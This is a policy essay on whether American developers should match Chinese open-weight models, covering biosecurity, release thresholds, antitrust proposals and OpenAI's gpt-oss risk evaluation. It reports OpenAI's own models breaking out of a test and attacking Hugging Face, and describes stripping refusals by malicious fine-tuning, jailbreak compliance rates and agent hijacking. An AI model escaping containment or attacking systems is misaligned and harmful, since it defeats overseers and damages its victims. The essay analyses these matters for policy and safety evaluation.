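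Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the attackers were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, which had broken out of a test (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). Two closed American models had attacked an American company, which used an open Chinese model to help understand the attack. That helps explain why supporters of open weights keep citing the incident.

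Hugging Face's experience supports part of this argument well. A defender in an emergency may need a model that no outside company can switch off or filter. Providers of closed models could partly solve this problem by approving trusted defenders in advance, but the defenders would still have to send sensitive data to the provider's servers. Hugging Face advises other companies to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

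The episode gives weaker support to the case for *matching*. OpenAI's models carried out the attack, and a model that trailed the best American ones was good enough to analyse it. Other parts of defence may need a more capable model than reading logs does, but the episode gives no evidence of this. R Street describes a similar case. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, which had found hundreds of flaws in the Firefox browser, to a small group of organisations. Within weeks the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same code with older open models, in Aisle's case by running many of them at once. It helped that they knew Anthropic had found flaws there. R Street concludes that restricting a model does not contain a capability. If that is right, defenders can also do much of their work with weaker weights that are already public.

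Hugging Face had its open model without any American company having to match Z.ai. Supporters can answer that the supply of Chinese open models may not last. Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls that could restrict "world-leading" language models abroad. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

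This is a good reason for defenders to want an American supplier. It also weakens the argument that an equally capable Chinese model is available anyway, because an American developer that kept releasing weights after Chinese developers had stopped would be giving attackers something new.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter three days later in a statement Anthropic published. He agreed with much of it and said that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights, but he rejected the assumption that wide access must help defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely that attackers would benefit more, and gave biology as an example. He said a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation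 Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

His example shows why a success in cybersecurity doesn't carry over to biology. A programmer who finds a flaw with an open model can write a repair, and millions of computers can install it within days, though many owners take longer, which is why attackers benefit too. A biologist who designs a vaccine with the same model still has to test it, manufacture it and give it to people. Also, almost every organisation has software to protect, but relatively few laboratories develop vaccines, so a developer could vet them and give them private access. Amodei's claim about the virus is a worry about future models, and he wants testing before release to decide the matter.

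### What a biological weapon requires besides text

Michael Frank, a visiting fellow at the Wilson Center, doubts that the danger in biology is nearly this large. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, he argues that a lack of information is not the main obstacle to making biological weapons. People also need practical laboratory skill, a laboratory, equipment and materials. Sellers and governments control some purchases, DNA synthesis companies screen orders, and the authorities may notice the attempt. A model that produces text removes none of these obstacles by itself. Frank concludes that Congress should strengthen biosecurity directly and leave open models alone.

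Critics reply that models can increasingly supply one item on Frank's list, skill. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* describes how AI can make planning, troubleshooting and coordination easier and cheaper. Much of an experienced laboratory worker's skill is troubleshooting, such as knowing why a culture died or which step to repeat. The article also acknowledges that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a weapons project, bought biological materials or run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous biological agent.

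A model's help can be dangerous even if it leaves other obstacles in place. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of clearing each of three independent obstacles: acquiring the skill, getting the materials and escaping notice. The attacker then succeeds one time in 1,000. If a model raises the chance of acquiring the skill to one in two, the attacker succeeds five times in 1,000, even though the other two obstacles haven't changed. Frank's argument holds without qualification only if one of the remaining obstacles is nearly impossible to overcome.

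His remedy does work in this example. If better screening cut the chance of getting the materials from one in 10 to one in 50, the overall chance would fall back to one in 1,000. But the screening would have to be in place before the weights were released.

Frank also describes fear of such catastrophes as a niche view in Silicon Valley. That doesn't quite fit OpenAI, which has rated a model High for biology since July 2025. Chinese developers of open models now share the worry too. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, told a symposium in Hong Kong that models would soon know enough biology to create new threats, according to Inc. Russia, a business magazine. He thinks attack and defence are harder to separate in biology than in hacking. Tencent says it limited its Hy4 model so that it can't turn basic knowledge of biology into practical synthesis instructions.

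### Bargaining with comparable models

Hedlin's remaining argument concerns diplomacy. Open models will probably need different safety rules from closed ones. If both countries publish leading open models, each gives up something similar by accepting rules for them, and the two governments can compare their promises. If only China publishes them, America would give up nothing by proposing such rules, and Beijing might see the proposal as a pretext for crippling China's AI industry.

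A government that asks its rival to accept limits is plausibly more credible when those limits will also affect its own companies. But published weights are less useful for bargaining than missiles, which two countries can agree to scrap, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. America could bargain only over future models, and the danger from those it had already released would remain.

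America also has leverage through access to its market. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, proposes that every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, meet safety requirements before entering that market. The rule would bind OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Moonshot, which answers much of Hedlin's worry about one-sided demands. It would have less effect on a Chinese developer that earns little in America, and it couldn't stop a determined person from obtaining weights through other channels. MacCarthy acknowledges that offshore services are a problem and proposes to address them through cooperation with China, so his plan partly depends on the agreement it is supposed to help bring about.

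The two governments have begun to talk without waiting for American open models to match Chinese ones. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue." By November the plan was to share good practice in testing advanced models and to set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Talks are a long way from common standards, so this doesn't refute Hedlin, but it does suggest that comparable open models are at most helpful rather than necessary.

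Hedlin has himself described obstacles that better American models would not remove. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. China has no specialised central body for AI safety like the American one, and several agencies share the work. The two governments will struggle to agree on limits if they don't know what their own companies' models can do, even if the models are evenly matched.

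### If the best Chinese model were rated High

Supporters of matching seem more united than they are because people can still disagree about whether the best open models are dangerous. If a Chinese developer published weights that plainly reached OpenAI's High level for biology, supporters would have to decide whether an American company should publish an equally strong model.

Frank's reasoning supports matching the Chinese models, since he thinks the physical obstacles mainly prevent harm. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* likewise rejects the idea that open models are inherently dangerous. Brookings more cautiously calls the lack of guardrails in open models "a fair critique," but answers that guardrails on closed models create security problems of their own. People can hold this view without thinking they are accepting more danger. But a company that would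 once have withheld such a model raises its release threshold by publishing it.

R Street would probably reach the same answer for a different reason. It acknowledges that open models carry risks, but asks whether restricting one supplier controls a capability or only decides who can get it easily. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter, argues similarly in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026). He says that a developer can cut off only its own customers, and that most developers of the strongest open models are beyond Washington's reach. Neither explicitly proposes a higher threshold. But if a foreign model's existence is reason enough to publish an equal one, the American threshold rises as foreign open models become more capable.

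Hedlin, by contrast, wants *safer* open models, and the federal payments he proposes would go only to developers that met safety criteria as well as performance criteria. A model that matched the Chinese one in biology but had no durable safeguard should presumably fail the safety criteria. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* takes a similar position. The American startup, which publishes weights itself, would widen access in stages, from a limited group to monitored public use and eventually, if the evidence allows, to the weights. It would also wait for defenders to prepare, and it is studying whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of training data.

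Thinking Machines judged its Inkling models mainly by whether they added material risk beyond what existing open models already posed. It calls a finding of no material added risk "important but not sufficient," and expects its approach to change as its models near the frontier. It hasn't yet said what evidence would justify each step. Still, a company that followed this path would have to stop matching the Chinese model once matching it became dangerous, and let it stay ahead until the missing safeguards were in place.

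That restraint requires somebody to test the models. MacCarthy writes that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because of a campaign led by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. He agrees with the campaigners that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks they went too far. For now, an American company can apparently build an open model to match Kimi K3 without any independent review of whether it also matches K3's dangerous abilities.

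## The compromise of leading just below the danger level

Some supporters of American open models want American developers to publish the best open-weight models in the world, as long as those models are safe to publish, and to keep frontier weights private. Competition could then push American open models closer to the release threshold without moving it. This plan works only if a model can be good enough to win users from the leading Chinese model but still too weak to be dangerous, which may be possible today but not a year from now.

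### Open releases in exchange for antitrust protection

In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration said that America should have leading open models. In *Build an American Third-Path for AI*, the newsletter editor Glenn complains that the plan made nobody responsible for this and left each developer to decide whether to release weights.

In the Manhattan Institute's October 2026 memo *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposed a way to get regular releases. Their proposal starts from the leading American developers' request that Congress give them a safe harbor from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. This legal provision would protect the developers from liability when they cooperate against security threats such as distillation, in which a Chinese company trains its own model on the answers of an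 American one.

Gupta, Fuller and Speer would grant the safe harbor to developers that commit to releasing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. They want a schedule because American open releases are currently voluntary and one-off. A startup that builds its product on an American open model can't tell whether a better version will follow, whereas Chinese developers keep publishing new ones.

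They acknowledge that this is hard to design. The released models must be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to existing firms' intellectual property. They argue that a zone meeting all three conditions exists, "even if it is narrow."

Part of their case is that American models would be safer than the Chinese ones they replaced, based on 2025 tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government body that tests advanced models. When testers used common tricks for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Determined attackers can strip such refusals from any open model, but honest users also face the risk of hijacking, in which an outsider gets an agent to follow the outsider's instructions. CAISI found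 that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than those built on American models.

The trade also depends on how much developers value the safe harbor, which antitrust officials doubt they need. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Official guidance from 2014 already says that companies are unlikely to break antitrust law by sharing technical information about cyber threats. Warnings about distillation look fairly similar to that kind of information.

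Developers would have more use for protection if they wanted to agree on how fast to develop AI. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that such agreements could look like competitors restricting output, and that existing safe harbors give only partial protection. A safe harbor limited to theft and distillation might therefore be too small a reward for giving away capable models every few months.

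### What Anthropic supports

In Anthropic's statement of 27 July 2026, Dario Amodei sounds similar but asks for less. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are valuable to businesses, developers and researchers. He opposes a blanket ban and thinks stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

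Anthropic wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei thinks testing should establish whether open models pose extra risk and whether developers can reduce it.

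He wants America ahead of China in AI generally, and for that reason supports tighter chip controls and action against distillation, but he never says in the statement that America should lead in open models. In a separate paper about 2028, Anthropic hopes that democracies will lead in the intelligence, adoption and worldwide distribution of models. A company could pursue all of these goals with closed models alone.

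AI Central's *Cui Bono* points out that these proposals match Anthropic's commercial interests, since chip controls and action against distillation protect its investment in frontier models. Commercial interest explains mandatory testing less well, because Anthropic's own models would also have to pass.

The compromise also depends on testing more than anything else, because a developer can't stay just below a danger level without knowing how close its model is to that level. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an American-led testing body, as reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, open and closed models from any country would have to pass before anyone could deploy them in the American market.

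The White House's voluntary review won't provide these tests because it leaves out open-weight models, according to people quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Carrying out the Manhattan Institute's plan would therefore require finding or creating another evaluator.

### When a suitable model exists

Suppose that usefulness and danger rise together, so that one number can describe both. Four quantities then decide whether the compromise is possible:

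- *A* is the level of the best Chinese open model.
- *b* is the advantage an American model needs over it to win users.
- *T* is the level at which a model becomes dangerous.
- *m* is the safety margin, the distance a developer keeps below *T*.

To win users, the American model must be at *A* + *b* or higher. To be safe to publish, it must be at *T* − *m* or lower. A suitable model therefore exists only while

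*A* + *b* ≤ *T* − *m*.

The margin exists because testers may underestimate how dangerous attackers can make a model. MacCarthy notes in Tech Policy Press that attackers can strip the safety controls from some open models in minutes. Attackers also have years to find better tools and methods, while testers may have weeks.

In invented units, let *T* be 100, *m* be 10 and *b* be 3, and let the best Chinese model start at 60 and rise by 4 a month. After *t* months, an American model needs to be at least at 63 + 4*t* to win users and can't go above 90. The range closes after 6.75 months, when 63 + 4*t* = 90.

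| Months | Best Chinese open model | Level needed to win users | Highest level with the full margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 63 | 90 |
| 3 | 72 | 75 | 90 |
| 6.75 | 87 | 90 | 90 |
| 7.5 | 90 | 93 | 90 |
| 9.25 | 97 | 100 | 90 |
| 10 | 100 | 103 | 90 |

At the start, any model between 63 and 90 satisfies the compromise. At 6.75 months only a model at exactly 90 does, and after that no model does. The Chinese model doesn't reach the danger level until month 10. For the 3.25 months before that, an American developer can lead only by giving up some or all of its margin. From 9.25 months, it can lead only by publishing a model that its own tests put at or above the danger level, which would make an American company the first to publish dangerous weights.

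During those months the developer also can't say that attackers already have an equally dangerous Chinese model, because they don't. Matching the Chinese model instead of beating it (*b* = 0) helps only a little, since the range still closes after 7.5 months, well before month 10.

The length of this awkward period is (*m* + *b*) divided by the monthly rise in the Chinese model, or 13 ÷ 4 in the example. It doesn't depend on where the Chinese model starts. The period is longer for a more careful developer. If the margin were 20 instead of 10, the range would close after 4.25 months, and the developer would then be tempted to shrink the margin for 5.75 months. Someone who relies on a wide margin to keep open models safe should expect to hear early on that the margin is making America lose its lead.

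If chip controls and action against distillation slowed Chinese progress from 4 units a month to 2, the range would last 13.5 months. But if Chinese engineers learned enough from openly released American weights to gain 5 units a month, it would last only 5.4 months.

Chinese releases could also stop before the range closes. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy, says that only a major security incident could change how Beijing handles open-weight releases. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) suggests that limits on them may now be necessary. If the best Chinese open model stopped at 80, an American developer could stay ahead indefinitely with a model between 83 and 90.

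A real model can be dangerous in several ways, and it has to stay below the limit for each. The range therefore closes as soon as one danger, probably hacking, reaches its limit, even if the model is harmless in every other way.

The condition also assumes that usefulness and danger can't be separated. Judd Rosenblatt rejects that assumption in Hindustan Times' *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*. He wants America to build the world's most capable open-weight model with the dangerous capabilities removed before release, and to guarantee federal purchases of models in which those capabilities stay absent under attack. If developers could do this, an American model could become more useful without becoming more dangerous, and the range would never have to close. Rosenblatt runs AE Studio, which helped develop one technique for this, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet used it to train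 a trillion-parameter model.

### Winning users without a more capable model

The advantage *b* depends on what users want, and an American developer can change it without making a model more dangerous. If Brookings is right that people adopt whichever models are best, *b* can't fall much below zero. But according to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese models "win today largely on price." Any company with servers can offer an open model to customers, and competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

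According to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, open models, some of them Chinese, handle about 25% of AT&T's AI use, and the company expects this share to reach 80% over time. AT&T says these models give it lower costs, more control over its data and a wider choice of suppliers, benefits that also have little to do with topping a ranking. ORF Middle East judges that Chinese open models are already good enough for most business work. If so, many companies would gain little from a model 3 units better, and might accept one that was slightly worse.

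Price alone may not attract companies to an American model. American Action Forum cites a study in which closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average. That difference explains why a company might leave OpenAI's closed models, but not why it would choose an American open model over Qwen, since hosts can offer both at close to cost. To be cheaper, the American model would have to use less computing power for the same job. A smaller, more efficient model might do that, but efficiency also makes a dangerous model easier for attackers to run.

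Permissive licences are a simpler way to compete. Among open models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese releases use the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute. Both licences let companies use, change and redistribute a model with few conditions. American developers could adopt them without training a new model. This would add little danger, because a licence won't deter someone planning an attack.

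Glenn would instead let developers charge verified companies, universities and government agencies for licences to run and fine-tune weights but not pass them on. The French company Mistral has used a similar arrangement for models such as Codestral, which developers can download for research but must pay to use commercially on their own servers. Glenn's licences would give American developers income from open weights, but they would also make *b* larger, because customers could get a Chinese model for free. Glenn concedes that a contract can't prevent a determined customer from copying the weights.

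American developers could also compete on reliability. CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned topics such as Tibet, even if the topic had nothing to do with the task. In June 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen reported that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the American government. The Manhattan Institute's paper cites both findings. The findings don't show that anyone planted the flaws, but a bank or a hospital could reasonably accept a slightly less capable model from a supplier without this problem.

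In the example, suppose that price, licences and reliability together reduced *b* from 3 to −5, so that users would choose an American model 5 units behind the Chinese leader. The range would last 8.75 months instead of 6.75. It would last longer only if *b* kept falling by 4 units every month, and eventually no licence would make up for the difference. These advantages last longest with customers whose work doesn't need the best model, so an American developer that kept its margin would probably keep those customers but lose the programmers.

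### Older models and regular schedules

Glenn proposes that developers release each model in stages. A developer would begin with paid access and limited licences, allow wider commercial use after more testing, and publish the weights for everyone once it had a newer model, "provided the earlier model has not crossed defined security thresholds." He calls the result a "frontier-minus-one" commons.

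The developer would give up less income this way than by publishing its newest model. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who has since joined OpenAI, wrote that developers recover their costs in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). Ball was arguing against government delays to closed models, but if he is right, a model's weights are worth much less to its developer after those months.

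A model isn't safe just because it is one generation old. If OpenAI set Glenn's security threshold at its own High level, it couldn't publish the weights of ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5.6 Sol, no matter how many successors they had. It would have to train a separate, weaker model for open release, or release one so old that few people would choose it over Kimi K3. Glenn replies that American models don't need to lead every benchmark as long as companies can easily swap one model for another. That is a good reason for a company to want several suppliers, but accepting that American models will trail on some benchmarks gives up part of the aim of leading.

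AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* raises the opposite objection, that caution holds open models back too much. But it acknowledges that the risks of models behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, while a frontier model may pose unfamiliar ones. A year of closed use gives a developer time to discover what a model can do, so it might justify a smaller *m*, though it doesn't change *T*.

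*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring large developers to publish small models distilled from their biggest closed ones. Researchers could study the small models to learn about the large ones. It could be easier to keep these models well below the danger level than last year's flagship, but they are meant for research and innovation and needn't outperform Chinese models.

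A fixed release schedule can also put pressure on safety evaluations. Suppose a developer must release a new model to the public every six months, and two weeks before the date an evaluator finds that the model has a serious hacking ability. Customers have planned around the release, and the developer may fear losing its antitrust protection. It can delay, publish a weaker model or press the evaluator to change the result. The evaluator will also know that a bad result could embarrass the programme's supporters in Congress.

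The Manhattan Institute's proposal partly addresses this problem by requiring a model to pass its evaluation before release, so on paper safety comes before the schedule. It is harder to say what the developer owes when no model can both pass and compete. *New Policy Memo*, which introduces the proposal, says that developers should have to release open models "that compete with the Chinese offerings." After eight months in the example, the best Chinese model is at 92. A developer required to beat it would need a model at 95, which can't pass with the full margin. If the developer only had to publish the best model that passes, it could release one at 90, keep its antitrust protection, and have much less reason to argue with the evaluator.

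### What to do once the range closes

The duty to publish the best model that passes is also one answer to the objection that the compromise is useful only while it is easy. The compromise tells American developers to publish strong models when that is safe and competitive, but people mostly disagree about what to do when it no longer is. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls Anthropic's statement ambiguous for this reason. It says that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Amodei leaves readers to draw "the obvious conclusion."

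That conclusion is presumably that developers shouldn't publish those models. Amodei doesn't say so, but mandatory testing would achieve little if a developer could publish a model that had failed. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that a law can't both let anyone publish any open model, whatever the government finds, and prevent catastrophic misuse.

Özcan and colleagues are clearer. They would base openness on demonstrated safety and withhold or restrict a model when there is a credible threat of misuse. Under that rule, an American developer stops at 90 while the Chinese model goes to 100 and beyond. America loses the lead in open models but keeps any lead it has in closed ones, and its release threshold does not change.

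Glenn's plan could lead to a different result. He would restrict models that cross independently evaluated thresholds, but he would also compare the help a model gives with that of "the best existing public model." At month 11 of the example, the best Chinese model is at 104. An American model at 104 would cross the danger level but add nothing to what people could already download. Glenn's two tests would then give conflicting results, and his plan keeps the threshold fixed only if the first test takes priority.

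Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, would rather not fight over open weights in advance. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and thinks governments will ban open weights after the first serious incidents. He concedes that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so a large attack may become possible before a small one has served as a warning. A later ban also would not recall weights that people have already downloaded.

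Amodei thinks testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He sees some chance of this because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. If both countries stopped at 90, the best Chinese open model would never reach the danger level. But once that model reached 90, an American model could no longer lead it by 3 units, and the two countries' developers would have to compete on price, licences and reliability.

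## How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. This is the best-documented American decision to publish weights. OpenAI released a model card, a paper on how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model, and a list of outside advice it had rejected, and one of the outside reviewers later wrote its own account. The scores are now out of date, since OpenAI then considered all its models well below High for cybersecurity and about a year later rated Astra Critical. But the release is still a good place to look for the influence of competition, because OpenAI judged gpt-oss against both its own fixed danger level and the Chinese open models of the day.

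### Why OpenAI wanted an open model

In February 2025, soon after DeepSeek published R1, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about releasing weights. Altman answered that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" (quoted in Willison), but that some colleagues disagreed and the matter was not the company's highest priority. In March he committed to releasing an open model. According to VentureBeat (2025), OpenAI planned to publish it in July and then delayed it until August.

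By the day of the release, OpenAI was describing open weights as a matter of international influence. In *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), the company said it wanted other countries to build AI on "US-led rails," and that powerful open models would give "swing states" a reason to choose democratic over autocratic AI. The post did not name China, but Altman did when he spoke to reporters. According to NDTV, citing CNBC, he said that without the release the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models, and that this was not the only factor but had "loomed large."

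This is unusually direct evidence that Chinese competition affected whether OpenAI published weights, but it is weak evidence of how much danger OpenAI was willing to accept. The company had no need to give away its best work since, according to VentureBeat, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and the open models themselves would make OpenAI no money. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the company was keeping its most valuable intellectual property private.

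In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model came close to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller closed models, on the main benchmarks. Part of its appeal was that it was easy to run, since it fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes.

### An attacker with a seven-figure budget

Developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated the potential for harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI objected that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. They therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it, which they called malicious fine-tuning, and tested the result.

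OpenAI imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good equipment for training models, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can improve one someone else has published.

OpenAI's High level for biology is about novices, but a test with a skilled attacker is still relevant because a novice doesn't have to do the retraining. Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, which a novice could download. The researchers also used specialist data that a novice probably couldn't have assembled, which makes the test stricter.

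They left out attackers with more money than this. METR (2025), a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and gives the example of a biology startup that heavily retrains gpt-oss for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI did not ask the reviewers to consider that case.

The researchers first retrained the model by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them. It kept its general abilities. They then made one version that specialised in biology and could browse the web, and another trained for hacking. They made no version for AI self-improvement, the third danger in OpenAI's framework, because they thought the model was far from the framework's High level and that a little more training would not change that.

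### Biology: about level with a model close to High

Biology was the greater worry. OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High for biology less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues gave the retrained model four written tests that approximate parts of the work of making a biological threat. They compared its results with those of human experts, o3 (one of OpenAI's most capable closed models) and the Chinese open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

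| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against the experts | Against o3 | Against Chinese open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | Within the noise of all three |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 80% | Below | About level | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above R1-0528 |
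| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

On the long-answer test, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the experts. A developer that tested only the model it was about to release would have missed this capability.

Published accounts differ slightly on how the models compared in hands-on knowledge. Wallace and colleagues put the retrained model one point above o3, Zhang puts gpt-oss 1.2 points below OpenAI's closed model, and OpenAI lists o3 as the top scorer. The paper and the model card used slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain some of the difference. The two models were probably level.

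The experts still clearly outperformed the models at finding laboratory errors. OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates take ProtocolQA, and every model scored below their median of 42%. For TroubleshootingBench, experts wrote down procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online, then introduced mistakes. No model reached OpenAI's warning level on that test.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. SecureBio also gave the models longer design tasks and had people test them by hand. Across all its work, it judged gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3.

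OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High, even after this retraining. Wallace and colleagues stress that the model was below o3 overall, and that o3 was itself below High. The margin below High was probably thin. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold and says it had beaten the expert baselines on all but one of four biology tests, ProtocolQA. The judgement that gpt-oss was safe to publish therefore depended heavily on its weakness at finding mistakes in laboratory work.

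A more inventive attacker might also have raised the scores further. Wallace and colleagues list several possible ways, including larger and more varied training data, better tools around the model, and further training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

### The comparison with Chinese models

OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It concluded that it would not, because another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests.

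Wallace and colleagues compared a version of gpt-oss that had a browser and special training with Chinese models that, on OpenAI's own tests, had neither. On the long-answer test, they did use trick prompts to get around the Chinese models' refusals. They acknowledge that this comparison underestimates the Chinese models' worst case.

The bias makes OpenAI's conclusion safer because it overstates the danger that gpt-oss adds. Suppose that gpt-oss and a Chinese model both score 50 as released, and that retraining would add 8 points to either. If a developer retrains only gpt-oss, it appears to add 8 points of danger, even though an attacker could already have reached 58 with the Chinese model. But because OpenAI did not retrain the Chinese models, its tests could not show how dangerous they already were. The Chinese models of 2025 may have been closer to the High threshold than their scores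 suggested.

Wallace and colleagues describe the released version of gpt-oss, without a browser, as "at or near" its rivals. That version is the fairest match for the Chinese models. They found that the retrained version was generally the most capable open model they tested. In the introduction to the model card, OpenAI goes further and says that existing open models came near even the retrained version on most tests. TroubleshootingBench was a clear exception, whichever version is compared.

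OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. While it was still testing, Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI added both to the comparison. SecureBio had already finished its analysis, so the only outside measurement still showed gpt-oss ahead of the best Chinese model SecureBio had tested. OpenAI relied on its own follow-up tests to show that the newer Chinese models had caught up.

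This is a small, real example of the moving target that Özcan and colleagues objected to. The capabilities of gpt-oss stayed the same during those weeks, but it appeared to add less to the danger because two Chinese companies had published better models. OpenAI never said how many points would count as a significant advance, so it is unclear whether it would have given the same answer if it had finished before those releases, with only the lead of 3 to 5 points to go on.

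Test scores also don't measure how easily people can use a model. Wallace and colleagues concede that they treated scores as the only determinant of added risk, and that ease of running or retraining a model could also matter. This omission is important for gpt-oss because OpenAI designed it to run on modest hardware.

### Hacking: little gained from retraining

The retrained hacking model did less well. OpenAI tested it on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, counting an exercise as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. The model scored 3 percentage points below o3 and only slightly above the ordinary gpt-oss. OpenAI also built five simulated networks in which a model had to plan and carry out a whole attack. No model did this unaided in any of the five.

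Most of the improvement in biology had come from removing refusals and adding a browser, and neither helped with hacking. The ordinary gpt-oss never refused the hacking exercises. The retrained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The model mostly failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a good approach too early.

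Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. They think that number would deter someone attacking a live system, where repeated failures attract attention, but that a well-funded attacker could manage it when searching published code for flaws in private. Zhang criticises developers for being vague about the attacker's resources, since the right number of attempts to test depends on the imagined attacker's time and money. OpenAI reported results for 12 attempts and gave the 367-attempt estimate separately.

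OpenAI compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with o3's. It asked whether gpt-oss would advance the open frontier in biology, where the model was strongest, but not in hacking. Chinese models therefore played no visible part in the judgement on hacking, which depended only on whether gpt-oss reached the fixed High level. That made sense in 2025, when every model OpenAI tested was well below High. But a later open model would be more likely to reach High in hacking than in biology, because hacking skill is so hard to separate from ordinary programming.

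### What outsiders could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper and results from a retrained o4-mini, and OpenAI received their advice before it ran the experiments on gpt-oss. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent.

The review led OpenAI to improve the test in ways that could have changed the result. The company added training data on laboratory errors, which made the retrained model a tougher test of the threshold, and fixed an old version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance. It also built TroubleshootingBench, whose questions a model couldn't have seen during training.

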